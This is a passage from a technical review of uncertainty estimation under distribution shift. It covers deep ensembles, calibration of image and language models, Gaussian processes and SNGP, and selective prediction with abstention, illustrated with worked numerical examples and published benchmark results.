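Entropy, another common measure of uncertainty, splits in a similar way, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members as the diversity term. Abe and colleagues reached the same conclusions with both measures.

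### Diversity at equal single-model uncertainty

If the usual argument for ensembles is right, this kind of disagreement should be more common on unfamiliar inputs. Diversity was indeed higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But each network is also less confident on shifted images, and less confident networks disagree more on any dataset.

Suppose that diversity averages 0.02 on images with low single-model uncertainty and 0.15 on images with high single-model uncertainty, whichever dataset they come from. If 10% of ordinary images and 40% of shifted images are in the high group, average diversity is 0.033 on ordinary images and 0.072 on shifted ones. Yet at any given level of single-model uncertainty, the members disagree no more on shifted images than on ordinary ones.

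Abe and colleagues compared shifted and ordinary images with the same average single-model uncertainty. If the shift itself made the ensemble members' predictions differ more, diversity would be higher on the shifted images at every level of uncertainty, but it was almost the same on both. The difference was about 1% for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, and for the older AlexNet on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. In most other cases it was a few per cent or not statistically significant. A few networks showed a larger increase on particular corruptions, such as the strongest Gaussian noise, but this was not consistent across networks.

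Exact Bayesian inference behaves differently. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, whose posterior has a closed formula, to 25 points with inputs between 0 and 5. The posterior variance was much higher for inputs between −5 and 0 than in the training range, even at equal levels of noise. They conclude that the members of a deep ensemble should not be treated as true samples from a posterior, and advise caution in using ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

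Diversity still has some use despite this result. It adds to the members' average uncertainty on every image, which makes the ensemble less confident than a typical member. The test also measured only whether diversity separates shifted images from ordinary ones. Among shifted images, diversity might still help to separate wrong predictions from right ones.

### One wide network against an ensemble

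Diversity also measures how much averaging improves the predictions. Take the Brier score as a sum over labels, without dividing by the number of classes. For any image,

$$\text{average Brier score of the members} - \text{Brier score of the ensemble} = \text{diversity}.$$

This again applies the rule that a variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average, here to each label's distance from the truth. If a larger single network improved on the same images that an ensemble improves on, diversity would mostly indicate where a better model would help.

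Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a similar network with wider layers. Both had a Brier score, summed over the ten classes, of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

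Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18, and any better model has room to improve on images it handled badly. Abe and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for two ensembles with matched performance and for two similarly matched single networks. Statistical tests could not distinguish the improvements of the ensemble and the wide network from those of the matched pairs. An ensemble of VGG-11 networks also scored nearly the same as the wide network, both on ordinary images (about 0.093) and on CINIC-10 (about 0.48).

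### Performance under shift follows ordinary performance

Among single networks, accuracy on ordinary test images predicts accuracy on a shifted set quite well, and the relationship is often nearly linear. A network is called effectively robust if it does better on the shifted set than this relationship predicts. For example, if networks with 95% accuracy on ordinary images usually reach 85% on new photographs, a network that scored 95% on ordinary images and 90% on the new photographs would be effectively robust.

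Abe and colleagues found that ensembles are not effectively robust. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, and lines fitted separately to the two groups had slopes that differed by at most 1%. The results for log-likelihood and Brier score were similar. Combining different architectures did not help, nor did methods that imitate ensembles with less computation, such as Monte Carlo dropout.

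The evidence on calibration is weaker. Even among single networks, expected calibration error on ordinary images was a poor predictor of expected calibration error under a shift, so there was no clear trend to compare ensembles with. A version of the measure based on squared gaps showed a clear trend from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, but from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 a straight line explained only about 11% of the variation because the architectures fell into two groups. Ensembles had no advantage on either pair of datasets. On CIFAR-10.1, however, they had somewhat lower expected calibration error than single networks with the same error on ordinary images.

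Abe and colleagues also confirmed that ensembles beat their own members. They still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. All their shifted datasets keep the original classes, so the results do not show how a single network would compare with an ensemble on an image that belongs to none of those classes, such as a house number.

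### Why doubling the width may not help

An earlier experiment seems to be evidence against this. Ovadia and colleagues had found that ensembles of ten networks were better calibrated than other methods on strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. To test whether the ensembles' greater total size was the reason, they doubled the number of filters in a 20-layer convolutional network and in a version with dropout. On images with medium or strong corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals.

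The two studies made different comparisons. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single network that already performed as well. The wider networks of Ovadia and colleagues did not meet that condition, because they gained no accuracy under medium or strong corruption. They were also smaller than the ensemble. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples a network's weights, because most layers then have twice as many inputs and outputs, whereas an ensemble of ten networks has ten times the weights.

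The direct comparisons between ensembles and a wide network tested shift with new photographs, while the filter experiment used artificial corruptions. Abe and colleagues found that some single networks departed from the usual trend under strong corruption, although the results for ensembles and single networks still overlapped.

The findings are therefore compatible, but they lead to different advice. A single network can match an ensemble, but widening a given network does not guarantee that it will. With spare computing power, training more copies of the 20-layer network would have worked better than widening it.

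### Architecture and pretraining in image models

The case for stronger models would be weak if models became less well calibrated as they became more accurate. Guo and colleagues reported this pattern in neural networks in 2017.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that this was no longer a general rule. They tested 180 image models from 16 families on ImageNet and shifted versions of it. The best models, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and MLP-Mixer (another design without convolutions), were accurate and well calibrated, and their calibration error rose more slowly under corruption than that of other families. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated under strong corruption.

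More pretraining data raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. For one network, expected calibration error after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with 1.3 million pretraining images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was a major influence on calibration. They warn that changing the number of bins can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and expected calibration error, because small bins inflate the error more for less accurate models. Model families ranked similarly by Brier score and log-likelihood, which don't use bins.

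They also asked whether accuracy or calibration matters more when a model can hand cases to a person. They compared a large network with a smaller one whose error rate was 8 points higher but whose calibration error was 0.009 lower. When the models handed over at most 70% of cases, the large network had lower total costs. This supports putting accuracy first, at least when the differences in calibration are this small.

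Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its expected calibration error of 0.094 implies an average confidence of roughly 77%. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an error of 0.038.

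This underconfidence lets accuracy fall somewhat more than confidence under a shift before the model becomes overconfident. If accuracy falls by 10 points and confidence by 5, a model that was 9 points underconfident is still 4 points underconfident. On ImageNetV2, the calibration error of the three newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Underconfident probabilities also tend to produce larger prediction sets, which may help coverage as starting with too wide an interval does, but Hekler and colleagues did not measure coverage.

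Temperature scaling on ordinary images can remove this margin. It reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest corruption levels. A user who expects a severe shift may be better off not rescaling such a network.

The advantage did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt, BEiT and two older networks to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images. Calibration error rose with the error rate for every network, although both were still lowest for ConvNeXt. They infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar photographs, but they did not test the possible causes separately.

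In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested pretraining more directly. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new mammography scanner, a different tissue-staining method or photographs from other places. Some networks started from random weights, and others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for general use. Those that started from foundation models were consistently better calibrated under the shifts, and the researchers attributed the improvement to pretraining after a separate comparison of model sizes.

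This is consistent with the earlier finding about pretraining data. Minderer and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining among pretrained networks, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretrained networks with networks that had no pretraining. For calibration, being pretrained at all seems to matter more than being pretrained on 300 million images instead of one million.

Combining three networks into an ensemble also improved calibration under shift, whether or not the networks were pretrained. Ensembles of pretrained networks gave the best results overall, so a stronger single model is a good starting point for an ensemble and doesn't necessarily replace one.

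Roschewitz and colleagues also fitted the temperature on ordinary held-out images plus about a tenth as many photographs of unrelated textures. For single networks, this usually improved calibration under the shifts, though it sometimes worsened calibration on ordinary images. For ensembles, it often made calibration worse, and the best procedure was to apply ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging.

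Pretraining on images from the task's own field does not always help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested encoders, networks that turn an image into features, on satellite and aerial pictures. Encoders pretrained on such pictures had higher calibration error under corruption than the others in all 15 combinations of corruption type and severity. They were also overconfident. The paper cautions that the choice of pretraining images may not be the only cause. It also reports that calibration on clean images is a poor predictor of calibration under a shift. Minderer and colleagues, however, had found that across model families on ImageNet, the models best calibrated on ordinary images were also the best calibrated on shifted ones.

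### Size and post-training in language models

Scale has not closed the gap in language models either, although they are far larger than most image classifiers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had each model answer each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

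Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated at every size when they answered directly. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size, so the effect of scale depends on how one measures confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the good calibration by the training loss, which penalizes a low probability for the correct text. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on questions where it is right 60% of the time. With two possible answers, its average loss is

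$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to about 0.673. Training should produce this easy improvement, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer.

This reasoning applies only to questions like those in the training data, because training never rewarded the correction on unfamiliar ones. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, for example, which is a set of questions about common misconceptions. The good calibration of base models on trivia and school mathematics is therefore weak evidence that they would stay calibrated under a shift.

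Most people use models after post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions or solve problems. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base model and a version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained with direct preference optimization (which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair), was significantly miscalibrated. Models were also miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident, because their most common answer was usually right even when it made up only a modest share of the 50 answers.

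Rewarding correct answers can have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and the paper's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that guessing is always the better strategy on most benchmarks, because they give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

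Post-training may create a distribution shift. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) treats the instruction examples as the training distribution and later exam questions as out-of-distribution. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, instruction-tuned models were more overconfident than their base versions, whichever instruction data they were tuned on. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for each correct answer slightly below full certainty, reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy.

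A model's stated confidence, in words or numbers, is another measure of uncertainty. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and task. Larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy was closer to this nearly constant level. If a model always states 90% confidence, the gap is 5 points when it is right 85% of the time, but 40 points when unfamiliar questions reduce its accuracy to 50%. No single temperature corrected the miscalibration. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the best temperature was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

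A larger model can give worse probability estimates than a smaller one at equal accuracy. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 1,436 difficult exam questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. The Brier score rose, meaning it got worse, with model size. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and this selection favours very easy and very hard questions, but the result is consistent with larger models being better calibrated mainly because they are more accurate.

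Training models directly for calibration has helped more than making them larger. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems to give well-calibrated confidence before and after reasoning. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar tasks, graduate-level science and trivia questions, but the models' stated confidence still did not fully match their accuracy. These models were much smaller than the strongest commercial systems of late 2026, whose calibration under a shift could be better or worse.

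## The case for measuring distance from the training data and abstaining

Even a strong model will receive some inputs that are unlike anything in its training data. For those inputs, a narrow interval depends on an assumption that the data cannot test, as in the example of a line fitted to a curve. Supporters of distance-based methods conclude that a system should measure how far each input is from the training data, and widen its interval or decline to answer when the input is too far away.

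Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, defend this as the safest strategy when one knows nothing about the answers to unfamiliar inputs. With ten possible labels, a uniform prediction has a Brier score of 0.09 whichever label is right. Any other prediction gives some label less than 0.1 and scores worse if that label is the true one. A classifier that gives truck 0.97 and divides the rest equally scores 0.19 if the answer is anything else. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that $x$ comes from the familiar domain, the prediction with the best worst case is

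$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - \pi(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of labels. If $\pi(x)$ is 0.5 for the truck prediction, the 95% set already contains all ten labels. The difficulty is to estimate $\pi(x)$, which an ordinary classifier does not provide.

Learning theory provides a second argument for abstaining. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about the structure of the problem or allowing the model to abstain. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a framework that allows abstention, called PQ learning. The classifier must make few errors on the shifted cases it answers and must rarely reject new cases from the training distribution, so it cannot succeed by rejecting everything.

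### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is the standard example of a model whose uncertainty grows with distance. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated and values at distant inputs are almost independent. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation, for example

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

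where the length-scale $\ell$ determines how quickly the correlation fades. Suppose that the function has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere before any data arrive. After training on answers with noise variance $\sigma^2$, its variance at a new input is

$$1 - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x),$$

where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds the correlations between $x$ and the training inputs, and $\mathbf{K}$ the correlations among the training inputs. Far from the data, every entry of $\mathbf{k}(x)$ is close to zero, so the variance returns to its prior value of 1 and the mean returns to 0.

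The table shows this for a single training answer of 2, with a length-scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01.

| Distance from the training input | Predicted mean | 95% interval for a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 1.70 to 2.26 |
| 1 | 1.20 | −0.37 to 2.78 |
| 2 | 0.27 | −1.68 to 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −1.95 to 1.99 |

Beyond a distance of about 3, the interval stops growing, and it contains the true value only if that value falls within the range the prior allows. If the true value at a distance of 3 is 5, the interval misses it.

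The kernel therefore determines coverage far from the data, and the training data give little evidence about which kernel is right there. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared kernels on tasks where the test inputs lay beyond the training range. For a ship's turbine at higher speeds than in training, the kernel above gave 95% intervals with 100% coverage, but they were twice as wide as the range of the answers. Choosing kernels by their performance on the training data reduced coverage to 80% and width to 1.39 times that range. For the heating needs of buildings with more glass than in training, choosing kernels this way raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

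### Keeping distances meaningful inside a deep network

Distances between raw inputs work poorly for photographs, because moving a cat a few pixels to the left changes most of the pixel values. A Gaussian process can use a network's features instead, but feature collapse may already have given a photograph of a garden shed nearly the same features as the training photographs of trucks.

Liu and colleagues try to prevent this with a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of the method, describes its two parts: an output layer that responds to distance, and hidden layers that preserve distance. The output layer is an approximate Gaussian process on the features. The hidden layers are residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input:

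$$h_l(x) = x + g_l(x).$$

If the correction $g_l$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times the distance between two inputs, with $\alpha$ below 1, it cannot cancel that distance completely. By the triangle inequality,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x - x'\| \le \|h_l(x) - h_l(x')\| \le (1+\alpha)\,\|x - x'\|.$$

After each training step, spectral normalization estimates the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds the limit.

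The bounds multiply from block to block. With ten blocks and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the network may shrink a distance to a thousandth of its size or stretch it 58-fold. Different inputs therefore cannot map to exactly the same point, but the features of a shed can still be very close to those of a truck. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together encourage features that reflect meaningful differences, though the inequality alone does not ensure this.

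They trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on corrupted images.

| Method | Accuracy, corrupted images | Expected calibration error, corrupted images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 72.9% | 0.153 | 3.9 ms |
| Gaussian process output only | 71.7% | 0.175 | 5.6 ms |
| Spectral normalization only | 72.5% | 0.178 | 5.2 ms |
| SNGP (both) | 74.6% | 0.090 | 6.3 ms |
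| Ensemble of ten | 77.9% | 0.087 | 38.1 ms |

Neither part improved calibration on its own, which supports the argument that a distance-sensitive output needs features that preserve distance. Together they nearly matched the ensemble's calibration in a sixth of the time, although the ensemble was more accurate. The experiments did not measure coverage.

Later evidence is mixed. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) compared several single-network methods of this kind and found most poorly calibrated under gradual shifts. Only SNGP was consistently better calibrated than an ordinary classifier. However, stronger distance regularization did not reliably improve calibration or OOD detection, which casts doubt on the distance-based explanation. On a simple two-dimensional problem in *Density-Softmax* (2023), SNGP assigned zero uncertainty to about half of the OOD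 points.

### Density and nearest-neighbour scores

A simpler approach measures how unusual an input's features are, without changing the trained network. It runs the network on all the training images, stores their feature vectors, and compares each new input's vector with them.

A density score is the density of an input's features under a probability distribution fitted to the stored vectors. This distribution is usually a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of a few normal distributions. An input is suspicious if its density is low. A nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from the new features to the closest stored vectors, for example the ten closest, and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Both scores rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are, but neither is a probability or an error size, so neither translates directly into an interval width.

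### Selective prediction

A ranking is enough to decide which cases to decline. In selective prediction, a system answers when an uncertainty score $\kappa(x)$ is at most a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise rejects the case. The fraction of cases it answers is the prediction rate:

$$\text{prediction rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\kappa(x_i) \le \tau\}.$$

*Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on errors and rejections. Many papers call the prediction rate "coverage", but it is a different quantity from the coverage of an interval. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) points out that most of this research assumes the data in use have the same distribution as the training data. Under a shift, the scores often come from out-of-distribution detection, and *Know When to Abstain* (2025)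 describes this connection.

A common way to set the threshold is to reject the 5% of held-out cases with the highest scores. The system then rejects more than 5% of new cases if they are unfamiliar. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, instead fix the rejection rate and use unlabelled data to find the matching threshold. This suits a clinic whose doctors can review only a fifth of the cases, but after a shift the clinic needs fresh unlabelled data to reset the threshold.

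For example, suppose that half of 1,000 cases are familiar, with 90% coverage, and half are shifted, with 50% coverage. The intervals contain 450 + 250 = 700 of the answers, so overall coverage is 70%. A detector then rejects 5% of the familiar cases and 80% of the shifted ones, without regard to which intervals are right. This leaves 475 familiar cases, with 427.5 expected successes, and 100 shifted cases, with 50. Coverage on the answered cases is

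$$\frac{427.5 + 50}{475 + 100} \approx 83\%,$$

at a prediction rate of 57.5%, which leaves 425 cases without an answer. To reach 89%, the detector would have to reject about 98% of the shifted cases.

The result also depends on which shifted cases remain. Coverage on the answered cases would be 74% if the intervals missed the true value in all 100 remaining shifted cases, and 92% if they contained it in all 100. A good score therefore has to identify the cases where the interval misses, and unfamiliarity is only a proxy for that.

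### Measured gains from rejecting unfamiliar images

Gustafsson and colleagues tested three scores on image regression tasks, using 90% intervals from a network that predicts a mean and a variance. The scores were the predicted variance, the feature density and the distance to the ten nearest neighbours. They set each threshold to reject 5% of held-out images. The table shows coverage on the answered images, with the prediction rate in brackets. The first three tasks use synthetic images and the others use real ones.

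| Task and shift | No rejection | Variance | Neighbours | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts, wider range than in training | 54% | 69% (0.69) | 86% (0.57) | 89% (0.54) |
| Cell counts, middle range missing from training | 66% | 65% (0.97) | 87% (0.54) | 89% (0.49) |
| Chair angles, wider range than in training | 62% | 65% (0.92) | 86% (0.70) | 90% (0.66) |
| Heart volumes, at another phase of the heartbeat | 73% | 75% (0.69) | 74% (0.91) | 75% (0.71) |
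| Skin lesion sizes, from another country | 80% | 80% (0.78) | 81% (0.93) | 82% (0.85) |
| Cell nuclei, from other hospitals | 59% | 59% (1.00) | 61% (0.85) | 60% (0.91) |
| Building areas, in another region | 70% | 73% (0.71) | 65% (0.84) | 77% (0.65) |

On the synthetic images, the density score restored coverage almost completely, and the neighbour score came close. The predicted variance did much worse, as expected, because it mainly represents noise. On the real images, no score brought coverage near 90% in these four tasks.

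Coverage on the rejected images, calculated from the table, differs widely between the tasks. In the first task, the intervals for the images that the density score rejected would have contained the answer only about 14% of the time. For heart volumes, coverage on the rejected images was about 68%, not much lower than the 75% on the answered images, so the score rejected 29% of the images but barely separated the failures from the rest. For buildings, the intervals for the images that the neighbour score rejected would have contained the answer about 94% of the time, so rejecting them lowered coverage.

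The kind of shift may be part of the explanation. In the cell-counting tasks, about half of the test images resemble the training images, so a detector can keep those. All the heart test images come from a different phase of the heartbeat than the training images, so those that remain after rejection have shifted too. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of the input distribution, but they leave the question open. They also added spectral normalization to the network and found no significant improvement for the density score.

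Ensembles did not solve the problem. With an ensemble of five, rejecting images by their density score raised coverage on buildings from 81% to 85%. On heart volumes, coverage stayed at 80% even after 35% of the images were rejected. Rejecting the heart images on which the ensemble's members disagreed most reduced coverage from 80% to 76%.

### Why rejecting wide intervals can backfire

A wide interval signals uncertainty, but it is also more likely to contain the answer. Rubi and Katz tested the rule of rejecting the widest intervals on 18 tabular datasets. The median probability was only 0.38 that an interval that missed the answer was wider than one that contained it. The rule therefore mostly discarded correct intervals. Width did predict large errors in the point estimate, with a corresponding probability of 0.72. Disagreement within an ensemble was only slightly better than chance at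 identifying intervals that missed, at 0.58 to 0.59.

In their own method, Rubi and Katz train a network to produce an interval, a point estimate and two scores called gates. The interval loss trains one gate to detect likely misses, and the point estimate's error trains the other. The system gives an answer only if both gates accept the input. At a prediction rate of about 70% and a nominal level of 95%, median coverage on the answered cases was 94.6%, compared with 88.7% when they rejected the widest intervals from the same network. The gates roughly halved the miss rate but kept somewhat wider intervals.

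These figures come from test data without a deliberate shift. To imitate a shift, Rubi and Katz took the input feature most closely related to the errors in each dataset and treated the cases in its top fifth as a shifted group. In this group, the gates' rejection rate rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 5 for width and 13 to 17 for ensemble disagreement. This is weak evidence about unfamiliar data, because the network had seen similar cases in training and choosing the group required knowing the errors. The answered cases also have no coverage guarantee, because selection breaks their exchangeability with the held-out data.

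### Turning distance into width

A system can keep a case instead of rejecting it, widen the interval in proportion to the case's distance from the training data, and use conformal calibration to set the scale. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) and *CREDO* (2026) present methods whose intervals widen where training points are scarce and keep the usual guarantee of marginal coverage. When the data are exchangeable, this shifts width toward the cases that need it more.

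Held-out errors don't show how fast the interval should widen outside the training range. Suppose the half-width needed for 95% coverage is $1 + r^2$ at distance $r$, and an analyst fits a straight line to held-out cases with distances between 0 and 1. At a distance of 5, the line gives a half-width of about 6, but 95% coverage requires 26.

*Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that converting feature distances into interval widths without robust calibration made the intervals too narrow. In *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026), the training and calibration data followed a clean wave, and the test data added new frequencies. The threshold learned from the clean wave could not correct the large errors on the test data. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data*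 (2026) proposes a rule that makes intervals more conservative as distance from the training data grows.

Weighted conformal prediction can abstain without a separate detector, by returning an infinite interval. Lawal and colleagues tested it on seven engineering datasets at a nominal coverage level of 95%. On the five where the test inputs lay entirely beyond the training range, it abstained on 98% of cases. But some of its finite intervals were unreliable. For the strength of old concrete, it gave finite intervals for only 3% of cases, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

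Under milder shifts, where old and new inputs overlapped, the method did better. On six of the datasets, it had 95% coverage on the cases it answered and 92% in the worst subgroup, compared with 91% and 83% for the unweighted version, which answered everything. Its abstention rate varied from almost nothing on large datasets to 76% on a small one about yachts. Exact weights led to slightly more abstention than estimated ones (28% of cases on average, against 26%), so bad estimates were not the cause. The yacht data had so few held-out cases that the method abstained on 31% of inputs even without a shift.

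### Shifts that a detector cannot see

A detector that uses only the inputs cannot detect a change in the answers alone, such as the change caused by the inaccurate blood pressure cuff. Lawal and colleagues studied a similar case, a cheap air-quality sensor calibrated before December and used through the winter. At most 1.6% of the new readings fell outside the earlier range of any single input, but the relation between the sensor's signals and the true pollution level had changed. They tested a Gaussian process, the standard example of a distance-aware method, and its intervals covered only about 71% of the true pollution levels.

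Feature collapse can also hide changes in the inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on images of dogs. A score based on distance to the nearest class in feature space ranked a dog as more unusual than an image from the trained classes only 53.7% of the time (AUROC 0.537), where chance is 50%.

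Li and colleagues also show that irrelevant features distort the distance. For networks trained on ImageNet, restricting the distance to the features that best separated a given foreign dataset raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But features chosen for one foreign dataset made others harder to detect. The right distance therefore depends on the shift, which nobody knows in advance.

Defenders can reply that a detector can be useful without catching everything. In the example with 1,000 cases, the detector missed a fifth of the shifted cases and still raised coverage by 13 points. Defenders can also combine a detector with other checks. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which studies how to detect abnormal brain recordings, found that accuracy dropped almost to chance on OOD data. It proposes using a detector to flag unfamiliar recordings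 and a separate uncertainty estimate to flag familiar but ambiguous ones. Either can refer a case to an expert. The only direct check for changes in the answers themselves is to collect some labels.

### Harmless changes and the cost of referral

A detector can also be too sensitive. Suppose that a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter, but coverage stays at 90%. A detector that rejects 80% of the brighter images would leave most patients without a prediction for no benefit. The clinic needs labelled images to tell this scanner from one that ruins the predictions. If the intervals contain the answer in about 90 of 100 labelled images, with a standard error of 3 points, the clinic has good reason to raise the detector's threshold.

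Someone also has to handle the rejected cases. Lawal and colleagues write that abstention "transfers the decision rather than resolving the uncertainty", and recommend reporting its frequency as an operational burden. At five minutes per case, the 425 rejections in the earlier example would take a doctor about 35 hours, and a sudden shift could produce them all in the same week.

Supporters answer that abstaining should be compared with giving intervals for those 425 cases, which would have contained the true value only about 52% of the time while appearing as trustworthy as the rest. Referral helps if the doctor, or a further measurement, does better than that. Reviewing the cases also produces labels for recalibrating the intervals, after which the system can start answering similar cases again.

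## Which methods keep their coverage when the data shift

Abstaining reduces the number of bad intervals that reach a user, but a system still needs good intervals for the cases it answers. Testing which methods provide them requires shifted data with known answers. Researchers have run several large comparisons on such data since 2019, first of calibration and then of coverage.

### Calibration on corrupted images

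Ovadia and colleagues compared seven methods, using 20-layer networks for CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks for ImageNet. They tested each method on images with 16 types of corruption at five intensities, giving 80 shifted test sets per task, all with the original labels. The ensembles had ten members. Variational inference used the mean-field approximation, and two of the seven methods applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer.

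The table shows expected calibration error (ECE). A quarter of the shifted test sets had an ECE above the upper quartile. There is no ImageNet result for full variational inference, which was difficult to get working on large datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, median | CIFAR-10-C, upper quartile | ImageNet-C, median | ImageNet-C, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
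| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |

On CIFAR-10-C, ensembles and dropout had almost the same median error, but ensembles did better under the more harmful corruptions. Their upper-quartile error was 0.110, compared with 0.174 for dropout and 0.288 for the plain network. The last-layer methods did not really improve on the plain network. On ImageNet-C, the ensembles' upper-quartile error was about half that of the next best method. Every method became less well calibrated as the corruption grew stronger, and good calibration on clean images usually did not carry over to corrupted ones.

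To make variational inference work on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues removed batch normalization (a standard rescaling step), changed the activation function and treated only one layer in each block as uncertain. The results for variational inference therefore reflect these changes to the network as well as the method.

### Tasks on which the order changes

On MNIST, variational inference had clearly the best Brier score of all the methods when the digits were heavily rotated or shifted, although it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits. It was less confident in general, and its confident predictions were more often right. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not carry over to other datasets.

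The ranking of the methods also changed on a task without images, predicting whether people click on an online advertisement. The data contain 37 million examples, and some of the features are category codes. To imitate codes that appear and disappear over time, Ovadia and colleagues replaced each code with a random one at a set probability. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout overtook them when more than 60% of the codes were random. Dropout also had the best upper-quartile ECE (0.116), and the ensemble (0.141) was slightly worse than the plain network (0.135). Temperature scaling worsened the plain network's Brier score.

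The ranking of methods can depend on the measure, even on a single dataset. On ImageNet-C, dropout had a much lower calibration error than the plain network but a worse median Brier score (0.754 against 0.733, summed over the labels). Its probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies but were less useful for separating right labels from wrong ones.

### Coverage and set size from the same predictions

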